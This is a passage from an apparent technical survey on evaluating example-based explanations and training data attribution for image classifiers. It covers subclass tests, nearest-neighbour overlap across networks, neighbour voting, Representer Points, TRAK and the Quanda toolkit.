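This retriever does fail the subclass test. With ten original classes split into two groups of five, it finds the right subclass one time in five. Hanawa and colleagues came close to running this experiment when they used cos(r, r′) alone as a metric. With two classes, this metric gives every training image with the predicted label the same top score, and its success rate on subclasses was around chance.

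One in five is therefore the score to beat. The table shows how several metrics did on subclasses with the three convolutional networks:

| Metric | MNIST, small network | CIFAR-10, small network | CIFAR-10, MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label only (expected) | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Cosine, pixels | 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| Cosine, penultimate activations | 0.89 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| Dot product, penultimate activations | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
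| Cosine, all hidden layers | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Gradient cosine | 0.97 | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| Influence function | 0.12 | 0.06 | Not run |

The penultimate dot product hardly improves on picking at random from the predicted class, and the influence function does worse.

But the subclass test does not fully solve the problem. On MNIST, the pixel search beats penultimate cosine without using the network. With a label filter added, the pixel search does well on both the class and the subclass test. Gradient cosine amounts to this filtered search for the two-class logistic regression, where it scored 0.98 on MNIST. Even on CIFAR-10, the filtered pixel search scores 0.39, which is higher than the 0.33 for penultimate cosine in the small network and not far below the 0.43 for gradient cosine. This comparison is rough because each model's score covers only the queries it classified correctly. A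 subclass score should appear next to the score of the filtered pixel search as a baseline.

### What the subclass scores reveal about the layers

The all-layer cosine has the highest subclass score on all three convolutional networks, but the reason seems to differ between digits and photographs. On MNIST, pixel similarity already finds the right digit 95% of the time, and the early layers preserve much of the image. The all-layer ranking also stayed fairly similar when the trained weights were replaced with random ones, so its subclass score of 0.98 is only weak evidence that it reflects what the network learned.

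On CIFAR-10, pixel similarity does poorly, and random weights gave an almost unrelated ranking. The scores of 0.50 and 0.71 must therefore come mostly from something other than raw pixel similarity, probably trained features. So on photographs, all-layer cosine is more likely than penultimate cosine to reflect what the network has learned about image content, even though it failed the randomization test on other data.

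Penultimate cosine's low scores may be due as much to the network as to the metric. A network that only has to separate two groups does not need to distinguish cats from frogs in its last layer of features. If it merges them there, a search on that layer may return a frog for a cat and fail the test, even though the result accurately reflects how the network represents them.

The test makes sense only if the models capture the subclasses, which Hanawa and colleagues checked with two-dimensional plots of the hidden activations. The plots showed fairly clear clusters for MNIST but only vague ones for CIFAR-10. Because they combine all the hidden layers, they can't show whether the subclasses are still separate in the last one. The authors could test this by freezing the network and training a linear classifier to predict the original classes from the last hidden layer's activations. If the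 classifier did well, that layer would contain the subclass information and the metric would be failing to use it.

The results were much worse in a stricter version of both tests, in which Hanawa and colleagues required all of the top ten images to match. With the small network on CIFAR-10, gradient cosine still passed the class test for 92% of queries, but passed the subclass test for only 1%. With MobileNetV2, the best metric on the subclass test was all-layer cosine, which passed for 16% of queries.

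### Should the example have to match?

Hanawa and colleagues present the class and subclass tests as minimal requirements for plausibility, and use only the randomization test for faithfulness. They argue that an explanation like "this is a cat because a similar image was a dog" looks logically broken. They cite research on algorithm aversion, people's tendency to stop relying on an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. Users who see a broken explanation may conclude that the model is wrong and ignore a correct prediction.

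They argue that only an example from the same subclass will satisfy every user, because people may group animals differently. They concede that some people would accept a frog as a reason for calling a cat an animal, since both have eyes. They assigned the classes to groups at random so that no metric would have an advantage from matching a particular taxonomy.

This is a reasonable defence of the tests as measures of plausibility, but it doesn't support using them to judge whether an explanation is faithful. The two aims conflict when the network confuses classes. Suppose a network gives many cats and dogs similar features and often mixes them up. It correctly labels a new photograph as a cat, but the training image with the most similar features is a dog. Showing the dog would fail the class test, but it would help a developer see that the network confuses cats with dogs, which showing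 only cats would hide.

The small CIFAR-10 network was this kind of model, since it misclassified 28% of test images. On the class test, penultimate cosine scored 0.78 and gradient cosine scored 0.99. Some of the penultimate search's failures may accurately reflect the network's confusion between classes. Gradient cosine largely avoids these failures because it uses the recorded labels, which identify dog images even where the network can't. Removing misclassified training images before computing agreement has a similar effect, because it removes examples of the network's errors.

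A less demanding test would compare the network's predicted labels for the query and the retrieved image. If the query were classified as a cat, a retrieved dog that the network misclassifies as a cat would then count as a match. But even this test would reject a correctly classified dog just across the decision boundary, which could be the best available evidence that the network nearly classified the query as a dog.

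The right choice also depends on what the examples are for. In *DualView*, Yolcu, Wiegand and colleagues (2024) repeated the class and subclass tests and added one for finding labelling errors. They gave some training images random wrong labels, trained a network, and ranked the training images by their total relevance, ignoring sign, across the test set. A score of 1 means all the mislabelled images came first, and a random ranking scores 0.5.

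| Method, on MNIST | Identical class | Identical subclass | Finding wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence function, final layer only | 0.107 | 0.096 | 0.991 |
| Gradient similarity | 0.979 | 0.975 | 0.030 |

Gradient similarity here compares the gradient of the logit for the query's predicted class with the gradient of the logit for the training image's recorded label, and divides by the size of the training image's gradient. It does very well on the matching tests but ranks nearly all the mislabelled images last. The influence function is at chance level on the matching tests but finds almost every labelling error, because it gives high scores to images with a large loss. The influence function is therefore clearly the better choice for cleaning a dataset.

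The influence function did better on CIFAR-10 with a larger network, where Yolcu and colleagues found that it scored 0.835 on classes and 0.480 on subclasses. They suspect that it did worse on MNIST because that network's final layer is much smaller.

Class and subclass tests have since become standard tools for the related task of evaluating training data attribution, which estimates how a prediction would change if certain training examples were removed or reweighted. *Quanda* (Bareeva, Yolcu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a toolkit for this evaluation that includes both tests among its ready-made MNIST benchmarks, along with one for finding mislabelled images. For attribution, a class mismatch is even weaker evidence of a fault, because training images of other classes can also affect a prediction.

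## Whether another trained network would retrieve the same images

Comparing two trained networks is a stricter test than comparing a trained network with a random one. A metric can rank the training images very differently for a trained classifier and a copy with random weights, but still return the same images for any network that has learned to tell the classes apart.

Suppose a second network, trained from a different random start, correctly labels the 6 that the first network labelled a 0, but retrieves the same three zeros for it. The zeros can't explain why only the first network made the mistake, although they may show what both networks represent as similar to the 6.

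### Counting shared neighbours

The usual measure is mutual nearest-neighbour overlap, which is the pool overlap of two networks averaged over many queries:

1. Pass the queries and the candidate images through both networks.
2. For each query, find the k nearest candidates in each network's features.
3. Count the images that appear in both pools and divide by k.
4. Average the result over all queries.

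The two networks can have different numbers of features, because the comparison uses only the identities of the retrieved images. Here is a small case with one query and six candidates:

| Candidate | Cosine to query, network 1 | Cosine to query, network 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.93 | 0.91 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| 6 | 0.20 | 0.35 |

With k = 1, the pools are {1} and {4}, so the overlap is 0. With k = 3, they are {1, 2, 3} and {2, 3, 4}, and the overlap is 2/3. With k = 4, both networks retrieve the same four images, and the overlap is 1. The overlaps expected by chance are 1/6, 1/2 and 2/3, so even the perfect score is only 1/3 above chance.

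Comparing pools at a single value of k doesn't measure the order of the images within them. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) cites a proof that, without ties, two networks agree at every k only if they agree on every comparison of the form "is this candidate closer to the query than that one?" This is because the image added when the pool grows from k − 1 to k is the one in position k. Reporting several pool sizes therefore recovers some of the information about order.

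### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues popularised this measure in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024). They hypothesise that networks trained on different data, for different purposes, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They compared 78 image networks by the ten nearest neighbours each network found for each photograph in a set of 1,000 photographs of places, where chance overlap is about 1%. Networks whose features were useful for more of 19 classification tasks also shared more neighbours with one another.

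The 78 networks varied in architecture, training objective and data, and one was an untrained ResNet-50. But 60 used contrastive training, which mostly teaches a network to give altered versions of the same image similar features, so the result is mainly about general-purpose encoders and only indirectly about classifiers.

Huh and colleagues also compared image networks with language models, using pictures and their captions. The highest overlap was 0.16, and they left open whether that counts as strong agreement. Most of the later dispute is about this comparison, but two of the replies are also relevant to retrieved images.

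Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) point out in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that searching many pairs of layers and reporting the best match inflates any similarity score. To correct for this, they shuffled the pairing of pictures and captions, repeated the whole search, and measured how far the real score exceeded the shuffled ones. Across 204 pairs of image and language models, measures that compare all pairwise similarities mostly stopped rising with model capability after this correction, while neighbour overlap still rose.

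However, the shared neighbours did not lie at similar distances. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) likewise finds that agreement weakens when shared neighbours must also have close cosine similarities. If an interface prints a similarity score beside each retrieved image, another network may therefore not reproduce that score, even if it retrieves the same image.

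The other reply, from Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, is about the size of the pool relative to the collection. Ten neighbours out of 1,024 is about 1% of the candidates. In the CIFAR-10 training set, 1% would be 500 images, far more than anyone shows a user. When Koepke and colleagues enlarged the collection and kept k at 10, the overlap between images and captions almost vanished. Pairs of image encoders held up much better:

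| Networks | Candidates | k | Chance | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image encoder and language model | 1,024 pictures with captions | 10 | 1% | 13.5% |
| The same pair | 15 million pictures with captions | 10 | Below 0.0001% | 0.8% |
| Two sizes of DINOv2, a self-supervised image encoder | 1,024 to 1 million pictures | 1 | 0.1% or less | 35–45% |
| Various pairs of image encoders | ImageNet, 1 picture per class | 10 | 1% | 48–68% |
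| Various pairs of image encoders | ImageNet, 20 pictures per class | 10 | 0.05% | 73–82% |

(A self-supervised encoder learns from images without class labels.) The DINOv2 row is the closest to what a user sees, because it concerns only the top image. Two related encoders often pick the same image out of a million, but more than half of the time they pick different ones.

The last two rows show how much a collection's class structure can add to the overlap between encoders. Koepke and colleagues explain that with twenty pictures per class, every encoder fills its pool with pictures of the query's class. Excluding the query, there are only 19 such pictures, so two pools of ten drawn from them at random would share 10/19 of their pictures on average, or 53%. The right baseline is therefore 53%, not 0.05%. Rescaling so that this baseline counts as 0 and perfect agreement as 1 turns 73–82% into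 43–62%, slightly below the range for one picture per class.

This baseline is much lower in most training sets. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, so two pools of ten drawn at random from the same class would share 0.2% of their images on average. A high overlap on CIFAR-10 would mean the networks agree on distinctions within the class.

### Classifiers with different seeds and planted differences

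The most relevant experiments are in *ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for measures of similarity between networks. The researchers trained groups of image classifiers, with five networks per group that differed mainly in their random seed. They deliberately introduced a difference between the groups, so a good measure should give higher similarity scores to pairs of networks from the same group than to pairs from different groups.

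In one test, Klabunde and colleagues put a small coloured dot on every training image, with a separate colour for each class. The dot always matched the class in one group, usually matched it in another, and was random in a third. Networks trained with reliable dots became less accurate when the dots no longer matched, which confirmed that the networks had learned to use them. The researchers then gave all the networks the same test images, with randomly coloured dots, and compared the ten nearest neighbours in the last hidden layer. In other tests, they planted random labels or varied the amount of augmentation, which means altering training images to make a network less sensitive to such changes.

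Overlap here is the number of images two pools share, divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. For a single query, this gives lower values than dividing by k but the same order. With three groups of five networks, 30 of the 105 possible pairs come from the same group, so a measure that ordered the pairs at random would score about 0.29. A score of 1.00 means that pairs from the same group consistently shared more neighbours than pairs from different groups. For ResNet-18 networks trained on 100 ImageNet classes, neighbour overlap scored 1.00 on both the dots and the random labels, and 0.79 on augmentation.

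This is good evidence that neighbours in activation space depend on what a classifier has learned. All the networks searched the same images, so the data alone can't account for the differences between groups. But the scores measure only the order of the overlaps. They would be the same whether seeds shared 80% of their neighbours and differently trained networks shared 40%, or the figures were 8% and 4%, though the two cases would mean very different things for someone looking at three retrieved pictures.

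### When two networks retrieve the same images

Suppose a classifier and a copy trained from another random seed share eight of their ten nearest neighbours for a typical query. The two networks may have learned the same similarities, in which case the retrieved images describe both faithfully. Alternatively, the shared neighbours may have been obvious from the images themselves, as a near-duplicate of the query would be.

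*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) argues that features depend on both the trained network and the images put through it, so the networks alone are unlikely to explain why their features agree. Koepke and colleagues warn that in a small collection, two networks may retrieve the same neighbour only because nothing closer is available. They removed near-duplicates from their larger collections, but most of the remaining matches between pictures and captions were near-duplicates that this step had missed.

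Comparing a classifier with its random copy helps show how much of its agreement with a network trained from another seed comes from training. If the classifier shares 80% of its pool with the other network and 70% with its random copy, most of the agreement was there before training. If it shares only 5% with its random copy, training produced nearly all of the agreement.

Two networks trained on the same data may learn the same similarities, and perhaps any competent network would. An explanation based on these similarities can still be faithful, since a true description of one network can also be true of another. But if both networks retrieve the same images, those images are less useful to a developer who is choosing between the two or trying to find out why they label an image differently, because that requires evidence that distinguishes them.

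### When they retrieve different images

Low overlap between the images retrieved by networks trained with different seeds can reflect real differences in how the networks behave. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports that one way of training on CIFAR-10 gives an average accuracy of 94.42%, but that some pairs of seeds differ by more than a percentage point. Two such networks must label more than 100 of the 10,000 test images differently.

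The retrieval may also be unstable. In the six-candidate example, network 1 gives candidates 3 and 4 cosines of 0.90 and 0.89, so a tiny change would swap one for the other in a pool of three. One check is to look up where each network's neighbours fall in the other network's ranking. With k = 1, overlap is zero whether one network's top image ranks fourth or 4,000th among 50,000 training images in the other, although fourth place is a near miss and 4,000th is a substantial disagreement.

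Third, the networks may behave identically but store their features on different scales. As the earlier rescaling example showed, a difference in scale can change which image a search on activations finds nearest.

For the same reason, evidence from model stitching doesn't settle whether two networks would retrieve the same images. In model stitching, researchers join the early layers of one network to the later layers of another with a small trained layer, and check whether the combination still works. Huh and colleagues cite stitching experiments in which self-supervised networks aligned closely with supervised ones. But the trained layer can undo a change of scale, which a nearest-neighbour search can't do, so two networks could be joined with no loss of accuracy and still retrieve different images.

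In the benchmark, Klabunde and colleagues compared ten ResNet-18 classifiers that differed only in seed. They found a rank correlation of 0.36 between neighbour overlap and the similarity of the networks' predicted probabilities. The correlation between overlap and differences in accuracy was −0.11, which is indistinguishable from zero. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) reports that neighbour overlap was the best measure on average at tracking predicted probabilities in this benchmark, but ranked anywhere from 1st to 18th depending on the network and dataset. Low overlap between two networks that differ only in seed is therefore weak evidence that they will classify images differently.

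### Neighbours from a separate encoder

If competent networks agree on enough neighbours, one might compute features once with a good general encoder, such as DINOv2, and use them to explain every classifier. The features would not need recomputing when the classifier changed, and the matches would often look excellent.

*Steering Self-Supervised Feature Learning Beyond Local Pixel Statistics* (2020) compares the neighbours that a self-supervised network and a network trained on ImageNet labels retrieve for the same queries, to judge the quality of the self-supervised features by eye. No published study seems to have tested whether such neighbours can explain a classifier that never used the encoder that retrieved them.

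Like a pixel search, this method fails the randomization test, because it doesn't use the classifier's weights. The images it retrieves could still match the classifier's own neighbours, and would then be a good prediction of what the classifier represents as similar. But the two sets are likely to differ when the classifier has a fault, which is when an explanation matters most. For example, a classifier that relies on coloured dots may group a bird with a bus because their dots match. A separate encoder that never learned to associate the dots with classes would probably retrieve more birds, so the user would see a sensible explanation with no sign of the fault.

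Measuring the overlap for each classifier would show whether a separate encoder retrieves the same images, but this requires the classifier's own features, and anyone who has those can search them directly. Someone who can see only the classifier's labels cannot measure the overlap. A separate encoder might still save time if occasional checks showed high overlap on the kinds of image being explained.

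The objection doesn't apply when the classifier is a linear layer on top of a fixed encoder, because the encoder's features are then the classifier's penultimate activations, which the ordinary nearest-neighbour search already uses.

### A graded comparison

To separate these possibilities, a researcher could retrieve a pool of images for each query with the network being explained, then repeat the search with several other networks, keeping the queries, candidate images and pool size the same.

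| Comparison network | What the overlap helps to measure | Existing evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The same network with rescaled units | Changes in retrieval without any change in behaviour | Worked examples only |
| Same training, different seed | How far the neighbours are specific to one training run | Klabunde and colleagues, for the order of overlaps |
| Different architecture | How far the neighbours depend on the design of the network | Huh and colleagues and Koepke and colleagues, mostly for general encoders |
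| Same architecture, planted difference | Whether the search responds to a known change in what the network learned | Klabunde and colleagues, for activations |
| Random copy | Agreement that was present before training | Hanawa and colleagues, for whole rankings |

The most informative result would be high overlap with another seed, clearly lower overlap with the planted difference, and very low overlap with the random copy. If the overlap were high in every row, the images would mostly reflect the data. If it were near chance even for another seed, the search could depend on something peculiar to the network or could be unstable, and the rescaled copy would help to tell which.

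The series also catches the seeded shuffle of the training images, whose overlap is at chance even with another seed or a rescaled copy.

A pixel search restricted to the predicted class is harder to detect. If two CIFAR-10 networks are each 94.42% accurate, both must be right on at least 88.84% of test images, and for those the search returns the same images with either network. With a copy that has random weights, the overlap falls to about 10%. The result therefore looks ideal unless the researcher gives each query the same label in every search, as in the randomization test.

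No published study seems to have applied a relevance metric to the whole series with the training set as the candidates. Klabunde and colleagues searched among images that the networks had not seen in training, which could make a considerable difference. If Schneider is right that a network with enough capacity ends up treating all training images of a class almost alike, their order in the last layer may depend on small differences that vary from seed to seed. Two classifiers could then agree well when retrieving a new image's neighbours from other new images, but much less well when retrieving them from the training images, which are the ones a user would see.

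## Whether the retrieved images had a part in the decision

When a search retrieves three zeros for the misread 6, this shows that the network represents the four images as similar, but not that training on those zeros made it answer 0.

Researchers have tried to show that the retrieved images had a part in the decision by using those images to choose the label, by removing training images and retraining the network, and by hiding parts of the training images.

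### Letting the neighbours vote

Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, keep the layers of a trained network but let the training images decide the label:

1. Pass the query through the network and record the output of every layer.
2. At each layer, find the k training images with the most similar outputs, by cosine similarity, and note their recorded labels.
3. For each possible label j, count the neighbours across all layers that have a different label. A high count means that the training images give j little support.
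4. Make the same count for a calibration set of labelled images kept out of training, using their correct labels.
5. Let p_j be the share of calibration images whose count is at least as high as the query's count for j. Predict the label with the highest p_j.

Suppose a network has three layers and k is 75, which gives 225 neighbours. For the misread 6, 200 of them are zeros and 25 are sixes, so the count of neighbours with a different label is 25 for the label 0 and 200 for the label 6. If 40% of the calibration images have a count of 25 or more, and 1% have a count of 200 or more, the system predicts 0, the label with the higher percentage. The 40% is the prediction's credibility, a measure of how well the training set supports it.

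Papernot and McDaniel set k to 75 in their experiments, and accuracy hardly changed:

| Dataset | Original network | Neighbour vote |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.2% | 99.1% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 90.6% | 90.9% |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 93.4% | 93.6% |

The neighbours do affect this system's decisions, but each has only a very small effect. If a training image is deleted from the stored set, the next nearest image replaces it, so the counts change by at most one per layer. In the example, deleting any single zero could not change the result. A user who is shown three of the 225 neighbours therefore sees very little of what decided the label.

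Dong, Boström and colleagues (2025) use fewer votes in *Obtaining Example-Based Explanations from Deep Neural Networks*. Their method, EBE-DNN, takes the outputs of one chosen layer, finds the k nearest training images by cosine similarity, and predicts their most common label. With k = 10, a user can see every image used in the vote. When they tested it on a ResNet18 network with a suitable layer, its accuracy was similar to the network's own on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. The choice of layer mattered much more than the choice of k.

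Su, Li and Lease (2023), in *Interpretable by Design*, apply the idea to language models. They fit a simple classifier, which they call a wrapper box, to a model's penultimate activations. It can be a nearest-neighbour vote, a decision tree or a set of clusters. In a decision tree, the training examples that reach the same final branch as the query vote on its label. With clusters, the query gets the majority label of the nearest cluster. On two text tasks and three language models, the nearest-neighbour version's accuracy ranged from 0.8 percentage points below the original model's to 1.0 above it.

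Su and colleagues point out that an explanation is complete only if the user sees every example the classifier used. Showing fewer makes the explanation simpler but less faithful, and the majority label among the examples shown may differ from that of the full set. If the classifier uses fewer examples, the user can see them all, but the predictions can be less accurate.

### The vote and the output layer

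The neighbour vote replaces the network's output layer, so the neighbours it uses explain a new system. In the two-feature network from earlier, the output layer assigns the query q to class A. The nearest training image is b, whose recorded label is B, so a vote with k = 1 assigns q to B. Showing b faithfully explains the vote, but it can't explain why the original network assigned q to A.

Two systems with similar accuracy can still disagree on many images. On SVHN, the network is wrong on 9.4% of test images and the neighbour vote on 9.1%. If they never make a mistake on the same image, they disagree on 18.5% of the test set. The agreement score would measure this directly, but even perfect agreement would show only that the two systems give the same labels, not that they reach them in the same way.

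Su and colleagues say that their explanations apply to the wrapper box and not to the original model, and that the two often make different predictions. Dong and colleagues go further and say that their examples give some insight into how ResNet18 classifies images, but their own results give a reason for caution. On CIFAR-10, the vote matches the network's accuracy at layers 16 and 19 but does much worse at layer 15. A cosine search at layer 15 uses only that layer's output as it is, whereas the network's later layers can transform the output and its skip connections can carry information around the layer.

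Six of the ten neighbours retrieved for a blue car are also blue, and Dong and colleagues conclude from this that colour contributes to the classification but matters less than shape. The neighbours are evidence that the layer represents blue cars as similar. To find out whether colour affects the label, someone would have to recolour the car and classify it again.

If an organisation uses the neighbour vote to make its decisions, the neighbours explain the last step. But they don't explain why the network puts those images close together, or which training images taught it to. A test by Su and colleagues shows how much this leaves out. They looked for sets of training examples whose removal would change a wrapper box's prediction. For the nearest-neighbour version, they found one for every test input, and in a task on detecting toxic language the median set had 211 of about 6,900 examples.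 However, as they acknowledge, they did not retrain the language model, which had already learned from all the examples. The removed examples could no longer vote, but they still influenced the features used in the search.

### Writing the output as a sum over training images

In one special case, the original output layer's calculation includes similarity to training images. Bareeva and colleagues describe Representer Points, a method based on this result, in their account of the Quanda toolkit.

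Suppose training includes a penalty of λ times the sum of the squared weights in W, and continues until the last layer reaches a minimum of the average loss plus the penalty. At this point the slope is zero for every weight, so the weights for class c must equal

−(r₁c x₁ + … + r_Nc x_N) / 2λN

Here xᵢ holds the penultimate activations of training image i, and rᵢc is its residual for class c, the predicted probability minus 1 if c is the recorded label. Taking the dot product with the query's activations x gives the logit, apart from the constant:

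logit for c = sum over training images of −rᵢc⟨xᵢ, x⟩ / 2λN

Each training image therefore contributes its similarity to the query multiplied by 1 minus the probability that the network gives to the image's recorded class. This factor is smaller for images that the network fits better. Suppose one image has a dot product of 9 with the query and a probability of 99%, while another has a dot product of 5 and a probability of 60%. Their contributions are in the ratio of 0.09 to 2, so the second image contributes about 22 times as much, although a plain similarity search would rank it lower.

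This explains the output layer much more directly than a neighbour vote does. But many networks are not trained this way, and for them the method fits a new last layer that meets the conditions. The sum also treats the features as fixed, so it leaves out each image's effect on the encoder. And it doesn't predict what would happen if an image were missing, because the other residuals would change too.

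### Training again without the images

The most direct test is to remove a training image, retrain the network and measure the change in its output, which is called the image's leave-one-out effect. Measuring this effect for every CIFAR-10 training image would take 50,000 further training runs, so training data attribution methods usually estimate it instead.

Even an exact leave-one-out effect can be misleading when images are redundant. If the training set contains two identical zeros, removing only one may have little effect because the other remains, even if removing both would correct the misread 6. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) lists the treatment of duplicates among the limitations of leave-one-out and influence functions. The three retrieved zeros look alike, so it makes more sense to remove them together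 than one at a time. A suitable control would be removing three zeros chosen at random.

*A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek, 2026) scores whole subsets of the training data by how much more uncertain the prediction becomes without them. It favours varied subsets, since a near-copy of an image already in the set adds little information. A nearest-neighbour search tends to return similar images together, because near-copies of a good match also rank highly.

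Influence functions, introduced earlier as a gradient-based metric, are meant to estimate the effect of removing an image without retraining. They assume that the training loss is bowl-shaped around the final weights, and calculate how far the bottom moves when one image's loss is removed. This works well for linear models such as logistic regression. A deep network's loss can have many low points, and training may stop before it reaches any of them. The surface may also be flat or curve downwards in some directions, which makes the calculation unreliable. Retraining from a new random start can also lead to a different low point.

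Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, compared several methods with estimates called datamodel scores. To get these, researchers train many networks on random subsets of the training images, then fit a linear model that predicts the output for one test image from which training images were present. Each training image's coefficient is its score. Getting accurate scores may take tens of thousands of trained networks, so the method serves mainly as a standard for judging cheaper ones. On CIFAR-10, the average rank correlations with the datamodel scores were:

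| Method | Correlation |
|---|---|
| TRAK, using 100 networks | 0.26 |
| TRAK, using 20 networks | 0.19 |
| Influence function | 0.03 |
| GAS (gradient similarity) | 0.03 |
| TracIn (gradient dot products added up over training) | 0.00 |
| Random scores | −0.03 |

These correlations cover only the training images with a nonzero datamodel score. The gradient-based metrics in Hanawa and colleagues' experiments passed the randomization test easily, but these results suggest that scores computed from a network's gradients can still give almost no information about which training images mattered.

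### Predicting what retraining would do

TRAK, the method that Park and colleagues introduced, tries to get most of the accuracy of datamodels from far fewer networks. It treats the trained network as if its output changed linearly with its weights. The network then behaves like a logistic regression whose inputs are gradients, and a good formula for leave-one-out effects already exists for that model. Because a gradient has one entry per weight, TRAK multiplies it by a random matrix to get a much shorter list of numbers, φ. The score of training image i for a query z is

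φ(z)ᵀ(ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹φᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

Φ is the table of these lists for all the training images, and pᵢ is the probability the network gives image i's recorded label. As in Representer Points, images the network already fits well get low scores. TRAK averages the terms of this formula over several networks trained on random subsets and sets the smallest scores to zero.

Park and colleagues also proposed a way to test any attribution method, the linear datamodeling score. It works as follows:

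1. Draw random subsets of the training set and train new networks on each one.
2. For each subset, record the new networks' output for a test image.
3. Predict that output by adding up the attribution scores of the images in the subset.
4. Compute the rank correlation between the predicted and actual outputs over all the subsets, then average over many test images.

Here is a small case with four training images, whose attribution scores for the query are 3, 2, 0 and −1:

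| Images in the subset | Predicted output | Output after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 5 | 2.0 |
| 1 and 3 | 3 | 1.1 |
| 2 and 4 | 1 | 1.4 |
| 3 and 4 | −1 | 0.2 |

The two middle subsets are in the wrong order, so the score is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. The score depends only on the order, so the difference in scale between the predictions and the outputs doesn't affect it.

Park and colleagues drew 100 subsets, each containing half the training set, and trained five networks on each. On CIFAR-10, the best version of TRAK they tested scored 0.355, which was much better than influence functions but still far from a precise account of each image's effect. They also chose TRAK's cut-off for small scores to maximise this same measure, which may have given it a slight advantage.

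*Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) examines where TRAK's errors come from. The linear approximation adds substantial error but still separates highly influential training examples from those with little influence. Shortening the gradients too much can destroy even this ability. The proofs cover models with fewer weights than training examples, but image classifiers usually have many more weights than examples.

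### How similar images do in these tests

Park and colleagues ran the same test on methods based on similarity between feature vectors. They found that these methods often retrieve convincing examples but, like influence functions, cannot meaningfully predict what happens after retraining.

Similarity alone does not show whether a training image made the prediction more or less likely. In the two-feature network, b has a cosine of 0.99 with q and a recorded label of B, so training on b should make the network less likely to assign q to A. An attribution method should therefore give b a negative score for that prediction, but plain cosine similarity gives it nearly the highest score possible. Making the score negative when the labels differ would help, but the score would still not account for how well the network already fits each image.

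Park and colleagues ran a more direct comparison on CLIP, which learns to give pictures and their captions similar features. For each of 100 picture–caption pairs, they removed 400 training examples, less than 0.5% of the training set, and trained again ten times. They then measured how far the similarity between the picture and its caption fell:

- Removing the examples that TRAK scored highest lowered it by 0.36.
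- Removing the nearest neighbours in CLIP's own features lowered it by 0.11.
- Removing the examples that TracIn scored highest had no significant effect.

The nearest neighbours seem to have had some part in what the network learned, since removing them had an effect, while removing the same number of examples chosen by TracIn made no clear difference. But the effect was less than a third of that of removing the examples TRAK chose. In one case, the nearest neighbour was a picture of a polar bear. TRAK gave it a negative score, which suggests that it had made the association harder to learn.

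CLIP isn't an ordinary classifier, and the experiment removed 400 examples at a time, so the result can't be applied directly to three MNIST zeros. Still, it shows why a user shouldn't assume the most similar images are the most influential.

### Random seeds

If someone removes the three zeros and retrains, and the new network classifies the 6 correctly, that could easily be luck. A network trained on the full set from a different random start might also have classified it correctly. Bareeva and colleagues cite evidence that, in practice, random variation between training runs outweighs the effects that retraining is meant to measure.

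Repeating the experiment helps, but it may take many runs. If 60% of networks trained on the full set misread the 6, and only 40% of those trained without the three zeros do, a researcher would need nearly 100 networks of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Comparing logits instead of labels should take fewer runs, because logits can change slightly even when the label stays the same.

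Averaging over seeds also changes the question. The user wants to know why this particular network misread the 6, but the average effect of removing the zeros describes what usually happens when someone trains such a network on these images. Park and colleagues note that the training data cannot explain a difference between two networks that differ only in their random seed. If only one of them misreads the 6, the zeros may still have contributed to the error, but something about that training run must have mattered too.

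A researcher could fix the seed so that the new network starts from the same weights, but removing even one image would still change the batches, and small differences can grow over a long training run. The researcher would still need to use several seeds to tell a real effect from chance.

### Quanda's range of tests

Because retraining takes so much computation, researchers also use tests that need less. Bareeva and colleagues built the Quanda toolkit to run both kinds in a standard way, and they treat feature similarity as an attribution method it can evaluate. The toolkit includes the class, subclass and mislabelling tests described earlier, the linear datamodeling score and several others.

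In the shortcut test, the researcher plants a feature that the network can use in place of the real content. Bareeva and colleagues added a yellow box to 20% of the pomegranate images in a dataset of small photographs. When a prediction depends on the box, a good method should give a high rank to training images that contain it. The test can leave out queries that the box probably didn't affect. This comes closer to testing influence than matching labels does, because the researcher knows which training images the network could have learned the shortcut from. But a pixel search might also find the yellow boxes, so the test needs one as a baseline.

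Another test counts how many different training images a method retrieves over many queries, as a share of the most it could retrieve. If a method shows the same three images for each of 100 queries, it scores 3/300, or 0.01. The test would show that the dot product tends to select the same few images. However, a method that chose images at random would also score very well.

Quanda's version of the randomization test treats a lower correlation as better, contrary to Binder and colleagues' advice, so the seeded shuffle would score well. The test also measures the wrong thing for attribution, because scores can depend heavily on the weights and still be useless for predicting the effect of retraining, as the results for influence functions suggest.

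Bareeva and colleagues published a comparison with the toolkit that covers Representer Points, influence functions, TracIn, TRAK and random scores, but not plain feature similarity. They used a single network for TRAK because the toolkit is meant to explain the decisions of one particular model, and they note that this makes TRAK less accurate.

### Hiding parts of the training images

Whole images are a coarse unit, since a network may rely on only part of each one. The method of Kenny and colleagues, mentioned earlier for its pool of 50 neighbours, matches parts of images instead. One version works on the last convolutional layer, whose output is a grid with a list of d numbers in each cell:

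1. Use an activation map, which estimates how much each cell matters for the prediction, to find the query's most important cell.
2. Compute the activation map and the grid of features for each of the 50 neighbours.
3. Keep only the cells whose importance is more than 1/α of the highest value in the same image. With α = 5, the setting they recommend, a cell needs more than a fifth of that importance.
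4. Among these cells, find the one whose features are closest to those of the query's cell, by Euclidean distance.
5. Show the neighbour that contains it, with a box around the matching part in both images.

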